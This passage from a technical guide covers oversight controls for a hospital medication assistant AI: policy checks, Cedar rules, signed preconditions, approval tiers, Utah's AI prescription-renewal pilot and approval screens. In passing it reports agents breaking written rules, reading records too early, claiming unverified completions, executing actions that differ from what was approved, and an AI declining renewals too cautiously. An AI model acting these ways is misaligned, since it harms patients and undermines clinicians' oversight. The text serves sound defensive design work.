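| Medical, manipulative user, two general tools | 78% | 0% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Medical, manipulative user, eight specific tools | 62% | 0% | Not measured | Not measured |

The zeros are guaranteed, because the guardrails reject exactly the actions that the test counts as violations. The figures without guardrails show that GPT-5 often broke rules it had been given in writing, even when nobody was trying to trick it. Those figures may be somewhat too high, because a run also counted as unsafe if the agent could not supply information that a check needed. Both models are now old, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra still read records too early in some of the runs described in the previous section.

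The guardrails did not reduce the number of completed tasks in any test. They increased it by a statistically reliable amount for the in-car agent, but for the medical agent only in comparison with the eight specific tools. After inspecting the recorded runs, Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped. When a check blocked an action, the message identified the requirement the agent had broken, and the agent could then try a permitted alternative.

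### Translating a written policy into Cedar

Hong's team wrote their checks by hand. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (June 2026) used language models to translate the same medical policy into Cedar, a language for access rules that Amazon Web Services released as open source. Each Cedar rule permits or forbids an action under stated conditions, and a forbid rule overrides a permit rule. The rules are kept in separate files, so a security engineer can review them without reading the rest of the program.

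One model wrote candidate rules. Cedar's tools then checked for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that had no effect, and another model judged whether the rules matched the original text. Cedar's tools can show that the rules are consistent but not that they are correct, so the hospital's pharmacists and privacy staff would have to compare the translation with what they meant.

The rule set permits every action it doesn't specifically forbid, so if a hospital adds a tool and nobody writes a rule for it, the AI system can use it. For a ward, it is safer to deny every action by default, so that a new tool stays blocked until someone writes a rule permitting it.

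Mondl and colleagues tested the rules on recordings of agents from Hong's three set-ups. They replayed each recorded call through Cedar and counted a run as blocked if Cedar denied any call in it. The last column below is their totals minus their figures for runs with a write.

| Ordinary medical tasks | Runs with a write | Of these, blocked | Runs without a write | Of these, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
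| Two general tools | 89 | 89 | 211 | 2 |
| Eight specific tools | 84 | 79 | 216 | 94 |
| Eight tools with Hong's guardrails | 86 | 85 | 214 | 82 |

Cedar also blocked all 99 runs in which the user was manipulative and the agent tried to write. Mondl and colleagues take the high rates as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than Hong's hand-written checks. They state that they measured coverage, not usefulness. A single rule that denied every write would also have scored 100% in the second column, but it would have made the assistant unusable for doctors.

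A replay cannot show what an agent would have done after a refusal. In live use, an agent that forgot to ask for confirmation would receive an error, ask the user, and perhaps complete the order correctly. The recorded agent has already finished, so the run counts as blocked. The rule requiring a user's confirmation before a write and a related rule about restating the patient's identity each fired 416 times. The recordings contain 358 runs with a write, including those with manipulative users, so these two rules could account for most of the blocks.

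Some other rules would cause trouble on a ward:

- One forbids the next tool call after any error. It fired 346 times. In Hong's tests, agents recovered by trying again after an error, and this rule would stop them.
- Another, copied from Hong's server, rejects a request for a test or referral if its stated priority is anything except "stat", meaning immediate. It suits the benchmark's tasks but would block a blood test marked "routine". It fired 280 times.
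- The allergy rule looks for words such as "allergy", "reviewed" or "none" in the user's messages. It does not compare the drug with the patient's allergy list, so a user who typed the right word could satisfy it without checking anything.

Mondl and colleagues acknowledge that rules this strict can lead developers to switch protection off. They also explain that Cedar doesn't store earlier requests, so separate software has to supply information such as whether the user has confirmed an order. If that information is wrong, Cedar's decision can be wrong too.

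### Reconciling the rule counts

The two papers describe the same policy with different numbers, because they count different things.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 88 | Requirements in Hong's written medical policy |
| 57 | Requirements that apply to the agent's behaviour and are possible with its tools |
| 34 | Requirements that code could enforce |
| 23 | Requirements that Hong's team coded |
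| 39 | Forbid rules in Mondl's published Cedar files |
| 19 | Cedar rules translated from the written policy |
| 20 | Cedar rules copied from the code of Hong's server |

The hand-written checks cover about two-thirds of what Hong's team thought code could enforce. Mondl and colleagues compare their own work with "23 of the 88 rules", which counts the checks against the whole policy, of which they are about a quarter. The 39 Cedar rules can't be compared directly with the 23 requirements, since one requirement may need several rules. The requirement for an unambiguous patient identifier, for instance, has one Cedar rule for reading and another for writing.

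About half of the Cedar rules reproduce checks that Hong's server already made, and several of the 19 translated rules also match the server's code. The Cedar rules probably cover some additional requirements, such as the limit of 50 records per search. But neither paper maps each rule to the original 88 requirements, so how much the Cedar rules add is unknown. The high block rates don't show this either, because they may include calls that Hong's server had already refused.

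### When a check blocks useful work

*ClinGuard* leaves a similar gap. Its policy software can approve a proposal, return it for revision, veto it or escalate it to a person. Wu and colleagues deliberately added faults to proposals, such as an invented policy number or outdated patient information. They counted a fault as caught when the expected check failed the faulty version and passed the original. The checks caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in proposals based on artificial records and 87.4% of 500 in proposals based on real hospital data.

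Most of the errors in the artificial set were missing documents. The original proposals already lacked the same documents, so the check flagged both versions. No proposal in the study reached approval, partly because the data did not include required forms and contact records. The test shows that the checks detect these faults, but not that they would let a correct proposal through.

Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, placed a program called MedGuard between medical agents and their tools, made the tools fail in controlled ways, and measured both completed work and errors. On one set of tasks that required the agent to act on outside data, MedGuard raised one model's successes from 519 to 726 out of 732. For another model, Qwen3.5-9B, harmful changes to the record fell from 12 to zero, but successes also fell, from 481 to 297.

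The cause was partly the wording of the errors. MedGuard had replaced detailed messages about invalid search terms with a general one saying that verification had failed. Qwen3.5 repeated the invalid request and never made the required write. A refusal on the ward should therefore name the failed condition, for example "the dose exceeds the pharmacy limit of 40 mmol", but leave out anything the user isn't allowed to see, such as the reason another patient's record is closed.

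### Signed preconditions for a prescription

The ward rule relies on the gateway to look up the facts. For riskier actions, a hospital can require each fact to carry a digital signature from the system responsible for it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) presents a working prototype of this, using the prescription of a controlled substance as an example.

Suppose Dr Patel decides that the patient in bed 12 needs oxycodone tablets after discharge. The assistant tells a central service, which Salfeld-Nebgen calls the hub, that it wants to submit this prescription. The hub returns a random identifier and a list of required evidence. The assistant then collects three signed statements:

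- The EHR confirms the patient's details.
- A drug interaction service confirms that it found no conflict.
- A licence service confirms that the prescriber's DEA registration is valid and covers this type of drug.

Each statement contains the identifier and an expiry time. The hub checks the signatures, confirms that all three statements belong to this request and have not expired, and applies a Cedar rule to the facts in them. The assistant carries the statements but cannot forge them, because it does not have the signing keys. It also cannot reuse yesterday's interaction check for today's prescription.

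The signed content has to be specific. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, the interaction service's reply marks the check as clear but omits the drug and dose. Including both would prevent an assistant from using one medicine's clearance for another.

A valid signature proves which system made a statement, but the statement may be false. The interaction service could have an outdated medication list, or a licence could lapse a minute after the check. Short expiry times reduce the second risk. Each extra service adds delay, so the method suits prescribing an opioid at discharge better than sending a routine message to the pharmacy.

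Salfeld-Nebgen imagines an AI agent that decides on its own that a patient needs a controlled substance. The DEA allows only the practitioner to make that decision and sign the prescription, so an American hospital could use signed preconditions only to stop a flawed prescription before the doctor sees it.

### Limits on sequences and totals

The ward rule, like the formula for effective permissions, checks one call at a time. To catch harmful combinations, Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds a history of the types of action taken in a session. The surrounding software keeps the history, so the model can't erase or change it. If *K* is the set of forbidden sequences and *h* the history so far, the software denies a new action *a* when

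*h* followed by *a* contains any sequence in *K*, in the same order

The actions in a sequence don't have to be consecutive. Suppose *K* contains "read medication list, then send message outside the hospital". If an assistant reads the list, checks a discharge date and then tries to email a transport company, the check would block the email. The assistant could still message the hospital pharmacy.

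This check uses the history of only one session, so it would not stop an assistant from saving the medication list to a shared memory and emailing it from a new session. The check can also block too much if the action types are broad. If the hospital forbade every message after the assistant read a medication list, the assistant could no longer do much of its ordinary work.

The policy check also needs a shared record of active orders and drafts so that it can add up the total dose of each ingredient. Two sub-agents might each draft a painkiller order within its own dose limit, one for paracetamol (acetaminophen) and the other for a combination tablet that also contains it. Together, the two orders could exceed the safe daily amount of paracetamol.

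Zhou and Zhang explain how to enforce such a limit when several agents work at once. Before an agent acts, the software must check the remaining allowance and reserve part of it in a single step. If these were separate steps, two agents could both see the last available dose and use it. If a request times out, the software should keep the reservation until it finds out whether the order went through.

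That uncertainty can produce duplicate orders. Zhan and colleagues simulated 60 writes that succeeded but whose replies never arrived. With the model Qwen3-8B, software that retried the request created 51 duplicates. MedGuard compared the record before and after the attempt, recognised the completed write and created no duplicates. It also created none with eight other model set-ups.

The comparison fails when the record is slow to update. In another test, the EHR temporarily hid a completed write from MedGuard, and none of four models finished any of the 60 tasks correctly. Writes by other users also caused errors, which matters on a ward where a nurse and the assistant may be drafting the same order. A hospital should ask its vendor whether the EHR can detect a repeated request by its identifier, which would be more reliable than searching for a matching order afterwards.

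### What code cannot check

The policy check can confirm that 40 mmol of potassium is within the limit, but not whether this patient should have potassium or whether Dr Patel should instead stop the diuretic that may be lowering the patient's level. A hospital can turn some clinical judgments into thresholds. Wu and colleagues, for example, represent unstable circulation partly as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes. A program can check whether a patient meets that definition, but some unstable patients will not.

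Code can catch only some invented facts. It can reject a reference to a guideline that does not exist, and *ClinGuard* requires every claim to point to a source, but the source may not support the claim. If the assistant writes "the patient tolerated this dose last year" and links to a real note, someone has to read the note to check whether it supports that statement.

These checks also miss much of what an agent writes to its user. Mondl and colleagues wrote no Cedar rules for four of the policy's eight sections, which cover matters such as clinical reasoning and how the agent presents itself. They also left out a requirement that the agent not claim to have completed an action without verifying it, because Cedar evaluates tool calls and not the meaning of a conversation. The hospital can avoid some of these false claims by having the gateway display a standard message, such as "Draft order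 created", only after the EHR confirms the action.

Hong and colleagues suggest adding a second model as a judge for requirements that code can't enforce, accepting that it will sometimes be wrong. Neither that model nor the fixed rules can make up for information missing from the record. If nobody entered the patient's penicillin allergy, an order for penicillin will pass the allergy check.

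## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

The policy check can hold an action until a person approves it, but the hospital has to decide beforehand which actions to hold. If the medication assistant needed approval for everything, nurses would have to confirm every look-up of a blood result. If it needed approval for nothing, a mistaken message could change a patient's treatment before anyone saw it. The hospital can avoid both problems by sorting actions into four tiers:

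| Tier | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the action without review |
| 2 | Runs the action and notifies a person |
| 3 | Waits for a qualified person's approval |
| 4 | Refuses, because the action is closed to the AI |

A tier never grants a permission. Even a tier 1 action has to pass the policy check.

### Sorting the actions

The hospital should list actions instead of tools, because the assistant can use the same messaging tool to tell the pharmacy a discharge date or to ask it to hold back a medicine.

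Next, the hospital excludes the actions that the law reserves for a person from those the assistant may take. In the United States, a practitioner must sign medication orders, with stricter rules for controlled substances, so signing goes into tier 4 however well the assistant performs. The hospital can also add to tier 4 other operations it wants to keep for staff, such as stopping an order.

For each remaining action, clinicians describe the worst mistake that could plausibly happen and answer four questions about it:

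| Question | Suggests a lower tier | Suggests a higher tier |
|---|---|---|
| How severe is the harm? | Wasted staff time | Injury, or exposure of private information |
| Can staff undo it? | Yes, completely | No, for example after the patient has taken a dose |
| How soon would someone notice? | Within minutes, during normal work | After days, or only once the patient is ill |
| How many patients does it affect? | One | Several |

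Averaging the answers would be a mistake, because three reassuring answers could hide an alarming one. The second and third questions also belong together, since staff can prevent the harm only if

time to notice + time to correct < time until harm

Suppose the assistant could stop orders, and at 5 p.m. it cancelled the wrong patient's blood thinner. Staff could restore the order in the EHR in a minute. But if the next dose was due at 8 p.m. and nobody looked at the chart until morning, the patient would miss that dose, and restoring the order wouldn't undo that.

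An action belongs in tier 1 if a mistake would do little harm even if nobody noticed. It belongs in tier 2 if a mistake could matter but the person who gets the notification would normally correct it in time. Tier 3 is for actions where a mistake could do serious harm before anyone corrected it, or could affect several patients at once. If clinicians can't agree, they should start with the higher tier.

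### Why data sensitivity is a poor guide

Approval tiers should be based on how an action could affect the patient's treatment, rather than on the sensitivity labels hospitals already give information. Tiers based on sensitivity would require approval to read a note from a psychiatric consultation but not to cancel a routine order for a blood thinner. Reading the note doesn't change the patient's treatment, and the retrieval filter has already limited the search to notes that Dr Patel may open. Cancelling the order could lead to a stroke, even though the order contains nothing that ward staff don't already know.

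Hughes (2026), in *Healthcare AI Governance*, argues that health care's access controls developed to settle who may see what information. The damage from an agent's action, Hughes argues, depends more on whether staff can reverse the action, whether it touches a live system of record, and how far its effects spread before a person sees them. The article is an opinion piece based on examples, but the blood thinner case supports its argument.

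Judging an action only by whether it can be reversed can miss the harm from disclosing information. Nobody can take back a medication list that has reached the wrong person, so whenever an action sends information to someone new, the information's sensitivity should count towards the action's severity.

### Where published schemes disagree

*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for organisations that build agents on its cloud, sorts agent actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously, medium-risk actions run while an operator is aware of them, and high-risk or irreversible actions need explicit approval. AWS recommends writing the tiers as Cedar policies so that the gateway applies them before the agent can act.

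*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a specification for connecting agents to an application's tools, also uses three levels of risk. Low-risk actions are reads and trivially reversible operations. Medium-risk actions are writes with reversible or limited effects, and high-risk actions are deletions, bulk exports and others with wide effects. OpenPort is stricter than AWS at the medium level, because a write becomes a draft unless a policy explicitly releases it.

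Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, focus more on the patient. In their roadmap for kidney care, agents carry out or propose actions within set limits and pass some cases to clinicians. They point out that decisions about acute kidney injury depend on how the patient's condition is changing, on competing priorities and on the care setting. A fixed label on a tool can't capture this, because a dose that is safe now may be harmful two days later. The roadmap is a conceptual review and does not measure whether sorting by patient risk prevents errors.

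| Scheme | What mainly determines the risk | What happens to an ordinary, reversible write |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Impact and reversibility of the action | It runs, and an operator knows about it |
| OpenPort | Risk label on the tool, plus policy | It becomes a draft unless policy releases it |
| Nephrology roadmap | The patient's condition and the care setting | The agent carries it out or proposes it, within its limits |

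If the assistant tries to send the pharmacy a discharge date, AWS's scheme would probably allow the message, while OpenPort would hold it for approval by default. Neither has a separate tier for actions the AI may not take even with approval, although both can block an action through permissions. A hospital benefits from defining that tier explicitly, because otherwise someone may assume that approval is enough to let the assistant sign an order.

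The schemes all use a small number of levels. Staff can remember three or four, and two people who classify the same action are more likely to agree. Each level also corresponds to something the software can do. A ten-point scale would need ten different software responses, or most of its precision would go unused.

One argument for more tiers is that a single approval tier treats very different actions alike. A nurse may be able to approve a letter to a care home, while a change to a patient's regular medicine needs a physician. More tiers also let a hospital reduce review gradually, for example by reviewing one action in ten before reviewing none. A hospital can get most of these benefits with four tiers if it records, for each type of action, who may approve it, how quickly they must respond, and what proportion staff check afterwards.

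### Draft-first writing

OpenPort can divide a write into three stages. In the optional first stage, called preflight, the gateway works out what the request would do and returns a code calculated from the details:

code = hash(tool, details of the request, expected effect)

The agent submits the request, which the gateway stores as a draft for a person to approve or reject. If the policy requires preflight, the gateway refuses a request whose hash no longer matches. A hash is a short value that changes if any of its inputs change, so this check prevents an agent from showing one action and carrying out another.

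The patient's condition can also change while a draft waits. Suppose the assistant drafts a potassium replacement at 9 a.m., a new result at 10 shows a normal level, and Dr Patel approves the draft at 11 without seeing that result. The order's details have not changed, so the first code still matches. Zhu and colleagues describe an optional second code, calculated from the relevant records. If this code covers the latest potassium result, the gateway will detect the change and refuse the order. The hospital has to choose which facts the code covers, because a code based on the whole chart would change with every new temperature reading.

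Holding an AI system's writes as drafts until a person approves them suits medication orders, which already stay as drafts in the EHR until someone signs them. It suits routine messages less well, because someone would have to approve each one. A reasonable compromise is to start every new kind of write as a draft, then exempt the kinds that prove safe. OpenPort recommends that these exemptions expire unless someone renews them.

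### Ten actions on the ward

The hospital might sort the assistant's actions as follows. The third and eighth would first need new permissions in the assistant's role.

| Action | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read this morning's potassium result | 1 | It changes nothing, and the grant covers one patient |
| 2. Search ward notes, including a psychiatric consultation | 1 | The user could open the same notes directly |
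| 3. Add a patient to the pharmacist's review list | 1, up to a cap | One mistaken entry wastes a few minutes |
| 4. Tell the pharmacy the planned discharge date | 2 | A wrong date could delay medicines, but the nurse can correct it in time |
| 5. Draft the potassium order that Dr Patel requested | 2 | It has no effect until Dr Patel signs it |
| 6. Draft a renewal of metformin for discharge | 2, or 3 if kidney function has fallen | The usual dose may no longer be safe |
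| 7. Ask the pharmacy to hold back a medicine | 3 | The patient could miss a dose although the order is still active |
| 8. Send the medication list to a care home | 3 | Nobody can recall it, and staff there may give medicines from it |
| 9. Stop a medication order | 4 | The hospital reserves this for physicians |
| 10. Sign a medication order | 4 | The law requires a practitioner |

The seventh action is only a message, so it is easy to misclassify. A physician should approve it because, if the pharmacy acts on it, the result is much the same as stopping the order.

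The sixth changes tier with the patient's condition. Metformin, a diabetes medicine, leaves the body through the kidneys and can build up when they work poorly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), a state review of AI prescription renewal, lists creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, among the results that matter when renewing it. The gateway could apply this rule:

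```
TIER 2 IF a kidney result from the last 7 days is available
    AND kidney function has not fallen by more than
        the pharmacy's limit since the last prescription
OTHERWISE
    TIER 3
```

In tier 2, the assistant drafts the renewal at the existing dose and notifies Dr Patel, who still has to sign it. In tier 3, Dr Patel decides whether to continue metformin before the assistant drafts anything, because it would be easy to approve a finished draft at the old dose out of habit. The renewal also goes to tier 3 if the result is missing. The gateway has to look up the result itself, as it does for allergies.

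### Capping small actions

The third action is harmless on its own but can cause harm when repeated. Suppose several nurses use the assistant during a shift, and it adds all 30 patients on the ward to the pharmacist's review list. If each review takes ten minutes, an urgent patient at the end of the list could wait five hours. No single entry would have needed approval, but together the entries have the effect of a tier 3 action.

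The hospital can calculate a cap from the total effect it is willing to accept:

cap = acceptable total effect ÷ effect of one action

If the assistant's entries may add at most an hour to the wait, the cap is 60 ÷ 10 = 6 entries on the list at a time. A seventh goes to tier 3, where the pharmacist decides whether to accept it. Blocking it would be worse, because the seventh patient's case might be urgent.

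As with total doses, the gateway must count entries across all users, conversations and sub-agents. OpenPort recommends quotas for each tool and each organisation that uses the system. These quotas mainly prevent overload and limit cost, so clinicians still have to set limits based on the effect on patients.

### How well agents complete ordering tasks

*PhysicianBench* has 100 tasks adapted from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. An agent has to search the patient's record, decide what to do, create orders or referrals, and write up the plan. Each task takes 27 tool calls on average. Software then checks whether the right orders are in the record, and a language model grades much of the reasoning and writing.

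The results from May 2026 cover 12 models, including these four:

| Model | Tasks completed in a single run |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, the best open model | 19% |

Developers have released stronger models since, so these figures probably understate what a hospital could use now.

GPT-5.5 completed 28% of the tasks in all three runs. If it had an independent 46% chance of completing each task in each run, that figure would be about 10% (0.46³). The model was therefore fairly dependable on some tasks and poor at others, which is a reason to set a tier for each action rather than for the model as a whole. The benchmark doesn't measure how much harm the failures would cause, and an agent could fail a task either by leaving out a referral or by ordering the wrong drug.

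*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations closer to ward work. In each of 324 sessions, a doctor makes four requests that build on each other, using phrases such as "given all this". Some sessions end with a change to the record whose details the assistant has to infer from the conversation. Leading models were unreliable in these tests, partly because they misunderstood what the doctor wanted. If Dr Patel says "and the same for the other one", the assistant should name the medicine and dose it has inferred before it drafts anything.

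### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah lets an AI system renew prescriptions, a step that normally needs a clinician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the company Doctronic to use AI this way for Utah residents. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, and it can be extended once by up to a year. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a medicine, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

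The agreement suspends enforcement of certain state licensing and telehealth rules but leaves federal law in place. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. A hospital in another state would need similar relief from that state to copy the arrangement.

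A patient first verifies their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The AI compares the prescription with dispensing records from Surescripts, a prescription data network, and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and refer it to a physician. The patient can ask for human review at any point.

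Physician review decreases in stages, an approach often called graduated autonomy:

| Phase | Cases | Physician review | Nearest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | 3 |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards | 2 |
| Three | Later patients | 5–10% each month, afterwards | 1, with sampling |

Accounts of these stages differ. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the first phase as 250 requests in each group of medicines. If the phase instead covered 250 patients in total, it would average little more than one case per medicine, because the programme covers about 190 medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires review of all 1,000 patients.

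#### Results so far

Seven months after launch, the programme was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time.

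The 91% figure is more useful because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Second reviewers might also have questioned some of the approved renewals if they had seen them. The reviewers worked for the company, but the state has begun an independent review.

Physicians considered the AI too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This change would make the system more convenient, but the existing agreement figures would no longer apply to the version in use.

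In later data reported by Nonalgorithmic, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September, or about a quarter at most. This is far below the 72% that the AI recommended for renewal. The two figures may measure different things, since some requests could end during the identity check or involve a medicine that is not on the list.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. An outside security test had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

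#### The dispute over renewals

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical assessment, because a patient may have developed side effects or may no longer need the same dose. The board also objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill in phase one. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

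In its May memorandum, the state compares the AI with ordinary practice, in which a covering clinician may approve a queue of renewals with little review of recent results. The state also concedes that recent results matter most for patients with chronic conditions, whom the programme mainly serves. Surescripts can show that a patient collected a medicine, but not that the patient's kidney function has since declined.

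The memorandum does not require access to the patient's health record. Under its preferred option, Doctronic would recommend that patients share their record or have a free video appointment, and would note their reasons if they declined. The state argues that a requirement would exclude many people without a regular doctor and add little safety, because the list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring.

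That argument is weaker for some medicines on the list. The same memorandum proposes removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and requiring blood tests for several other medicines. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, it proposes asking patients about bleeding before every refill, a physician visit at about 90 days and current laboratory results on file. Any sign of bleeding would send the case to a physician. These tiers change with context, much like the ward's rule for metformin.

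Utah has meanwhile expanded the experiment to include pilots with three more companies, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, are involved (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

### Evidence for a lower tier

One of those companies, Legion, renews psychiatric medicines under numerical tests that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has published. Physicians review the first 250 requests before renewal and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after renewal and must agree on more than 99%. Doctronic tracks the same measure under its agreement but has no pass mark to meet. Its rates of 91% and 97% would both fail Legion's first test.

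Even a pass leaves some doubt. Legion could pass the first test with four disagreements in 250 cases, or 1.6%, but a true rate of about 3.6% would still be consistent with that result at 95% confidence. For serious errors, a hospital can use a simple approximation. If reviewers find none in *n* cases, then with 95% confidence

true error rate < 3 ÷ *n*

If no serious errors occur in 250 cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the serious error rate is about 1.2%. After 1,000 cases without one, the limit is about 0.3%. To show that serious errors occur less than once in 1,000 actions, the hospital needs about 3,000 cases without one. A single ward might take years to collect that many, so some actions should stay in tier 3 however good the early results look.

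The cases also have to involve the same action and similar patients. A thousand correct renewals for people with healthy kidneys are weak evidence that the AI will be right for patients whose kidney function has fallen. Reviewers should be independent of the vendor and count harmful errors separately from minor disagreements, since even with 99% agreement, the remaining 1% could include dangerous errors. The hospital also needs to check what happened to patients afterwards, because a physician and an AI can agree on the wrong dose. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warn that accuracy on past records does not establish usefulness in care, and call for tests on new patients and continued monitoring.

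An action that meets these conditions should move down one tier at a time. Moving it back up should require much less evidence. One serious error is enough to return an action to tier 3 while staff investigate.

### Who may change a tier

According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can't approve a programme without working with the agency that regulates the industry. Changes to Doctronic's safety plan need written approval from the office's director, who must first consult the licensing division.

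A hospital can divide the decision in a similar way. The team that runs the assistant proposes a lower tier and presents the evidence. Medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders then decide, and someone outside the team changes the policy file, which neither the vendor nor the assistant should be able to edit. The medical board's complaint is a reason to consult clinicians before launch. Any nurse in charge or pharmacist on duty, however, should be able to raise a tier immediately.

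An emergency does not lower an action's tier. If a patient's potassium falls dangerously low at night, the physician can enter the order directly, and the assistant can find results and prepare a draft. Utah already gives emergency power over refills to a person, the pharmacist, who may dispense a limited supply of a non-controlled medicine without the prescriber's authorisation.

A tier 3 action can also become urgent while it waits for approval. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. Doing nothing is not always safe on a ward, because if the assistant has asked to hold back a medicine and nobody answers, the patient may receive a dose they should not have. The hospital should therefore set a deadline for each tier 3 action and have the software page a named clinician before it passes. The software must never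 treat an unanswered request as approved.

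## Making human approval catch errors

Tier 3 actions wait for a person's approval. This protects the patient only if the approver can recognise a wrong action and the software runs exactly what they approved. Software can guarantee the second condition, but the first depends on how carefully people review AI output, and studies of clinicians and computer users suggest that they often miss errors.

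### What a valid approval needs

Suppose the patient in bed 12 has taken potassium tablets for two days, and a 1 p.m. blood sample shows a potassium level of 5.8 mmol/L, which is too high. A nurse asks the assistant to tell the pharmacy to withhold the 6 p.m. dose. The hospital has put such requests in tier 3, so the gateway stores the message and sends Dr Patel a request to approve it.

The approver's own role must include permission for what the action will do. If the gateway checked only for permission to message the pharmacy, the clerk could approve this request. The gateway should instead require the "stop a medication order" permission, which only physicians have.

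The approval should also go directly from Dr Patel's screen to the gateway, under Dr Patel's own login. If Dr Patel typed "yes" to the assistant instead, the gateway would have only the model's output as evidence that a physician had agreed.

The screen might look like this:

```
APPROVE BY 5:00 p.m.
Patient:    Bed 12, record 7741, name and date of birth
Action:     Ask pharmacy to hold back potassium chloride,
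            40 mmol, oral, due 6:00 p.m. today (one dose)
Effect:     The patient misses this dose; the order stays active
Requested:  Ward nurse, through the medication assistant
Evidence:   Potassium 5.8 mmol/L, sample taken 1:00 p.m. [open]
Uncertain:  One sample only; no repeat result yet
```

The gateway fills in these fields from the stored request and the EHR because the assistant's summary could repeat the assistant's mistake. The last line matters because a reviewer may not think to ask about a test that nobody has done.

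Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the screen's contents matter. They asked 80 volunteers to review the actions of an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent then asked to send the auditor a file it had built from the raw invoices. The recipient and file name looked harmless, and only the earlier steps revealed the problem. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about forbidden actions.

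| What the screen showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to its evidence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people still approved about a quarter of the forbidden actions and took twice as long as with the short description.

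Each approval must also cover one specified action and expire after one use. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about three agent products whose approvals failed in this way. In 12 of them, the approval never covered what the software ran. The coding tool Cursor, for instance, showed users a command but hid some of its arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. The vendors have fixed the problems in all 17, and 13 concern a single product, so the collection shows how approvals fail but not how often.

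The ward would have the same problem if Dr Patel approved withholding one dose but the assistant's message asked the pharmacy to withhold the medicine until further notice. The code that OpenPort calculates from a request's details would catch this mismatch. An expiry time of 5 p.m. would stop the software from using the approval after the dose was due, but neither control would detect a new blood result at 2:30.

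### When the facts change after approval

The request could go wrong like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:30 p.m. | The assistant proposes holding back the dose and cites the result of 5.8 |
| 1:40 p.m. | Dr Patel opens the result and approves |
| 1:41 p.m. | The pharmacy's messaging system is offline, so the request waits in a queue |
| 2:30 p.m. | The laboratory reports 3.1 from a repeat sample; damaged blood cells had falsely raised the first result |
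| 2:45 p.m. | The messaging system recovers and is ready to send the request |

Dr Patel made a reasonable decision at 1:40. By 2:45, the same action would withhold potassium from a patient who needs it, and low potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. The approval is genuine, has not expired and exactly matches the message, so a system that checked only those three things would send the message.

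Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorisation, which makes the deciding check at the moment the action takes effect. For this request, the rule could be:

```
SEND the request ONLY IF one approval meets every condition:
    it is unused and unexpired, and the approver has not withdrawn it
    it names this patient, medicine, dose and time
    the latest potassium result is the one the approver saw
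    every earlier step it depends on is complete
    the task it belongs to is still open
OTHERWISE
    STOP and ask for a new decision
```

At 2:45, the third condition fails. The gateway stops the message and shows Dr Patel the new result.

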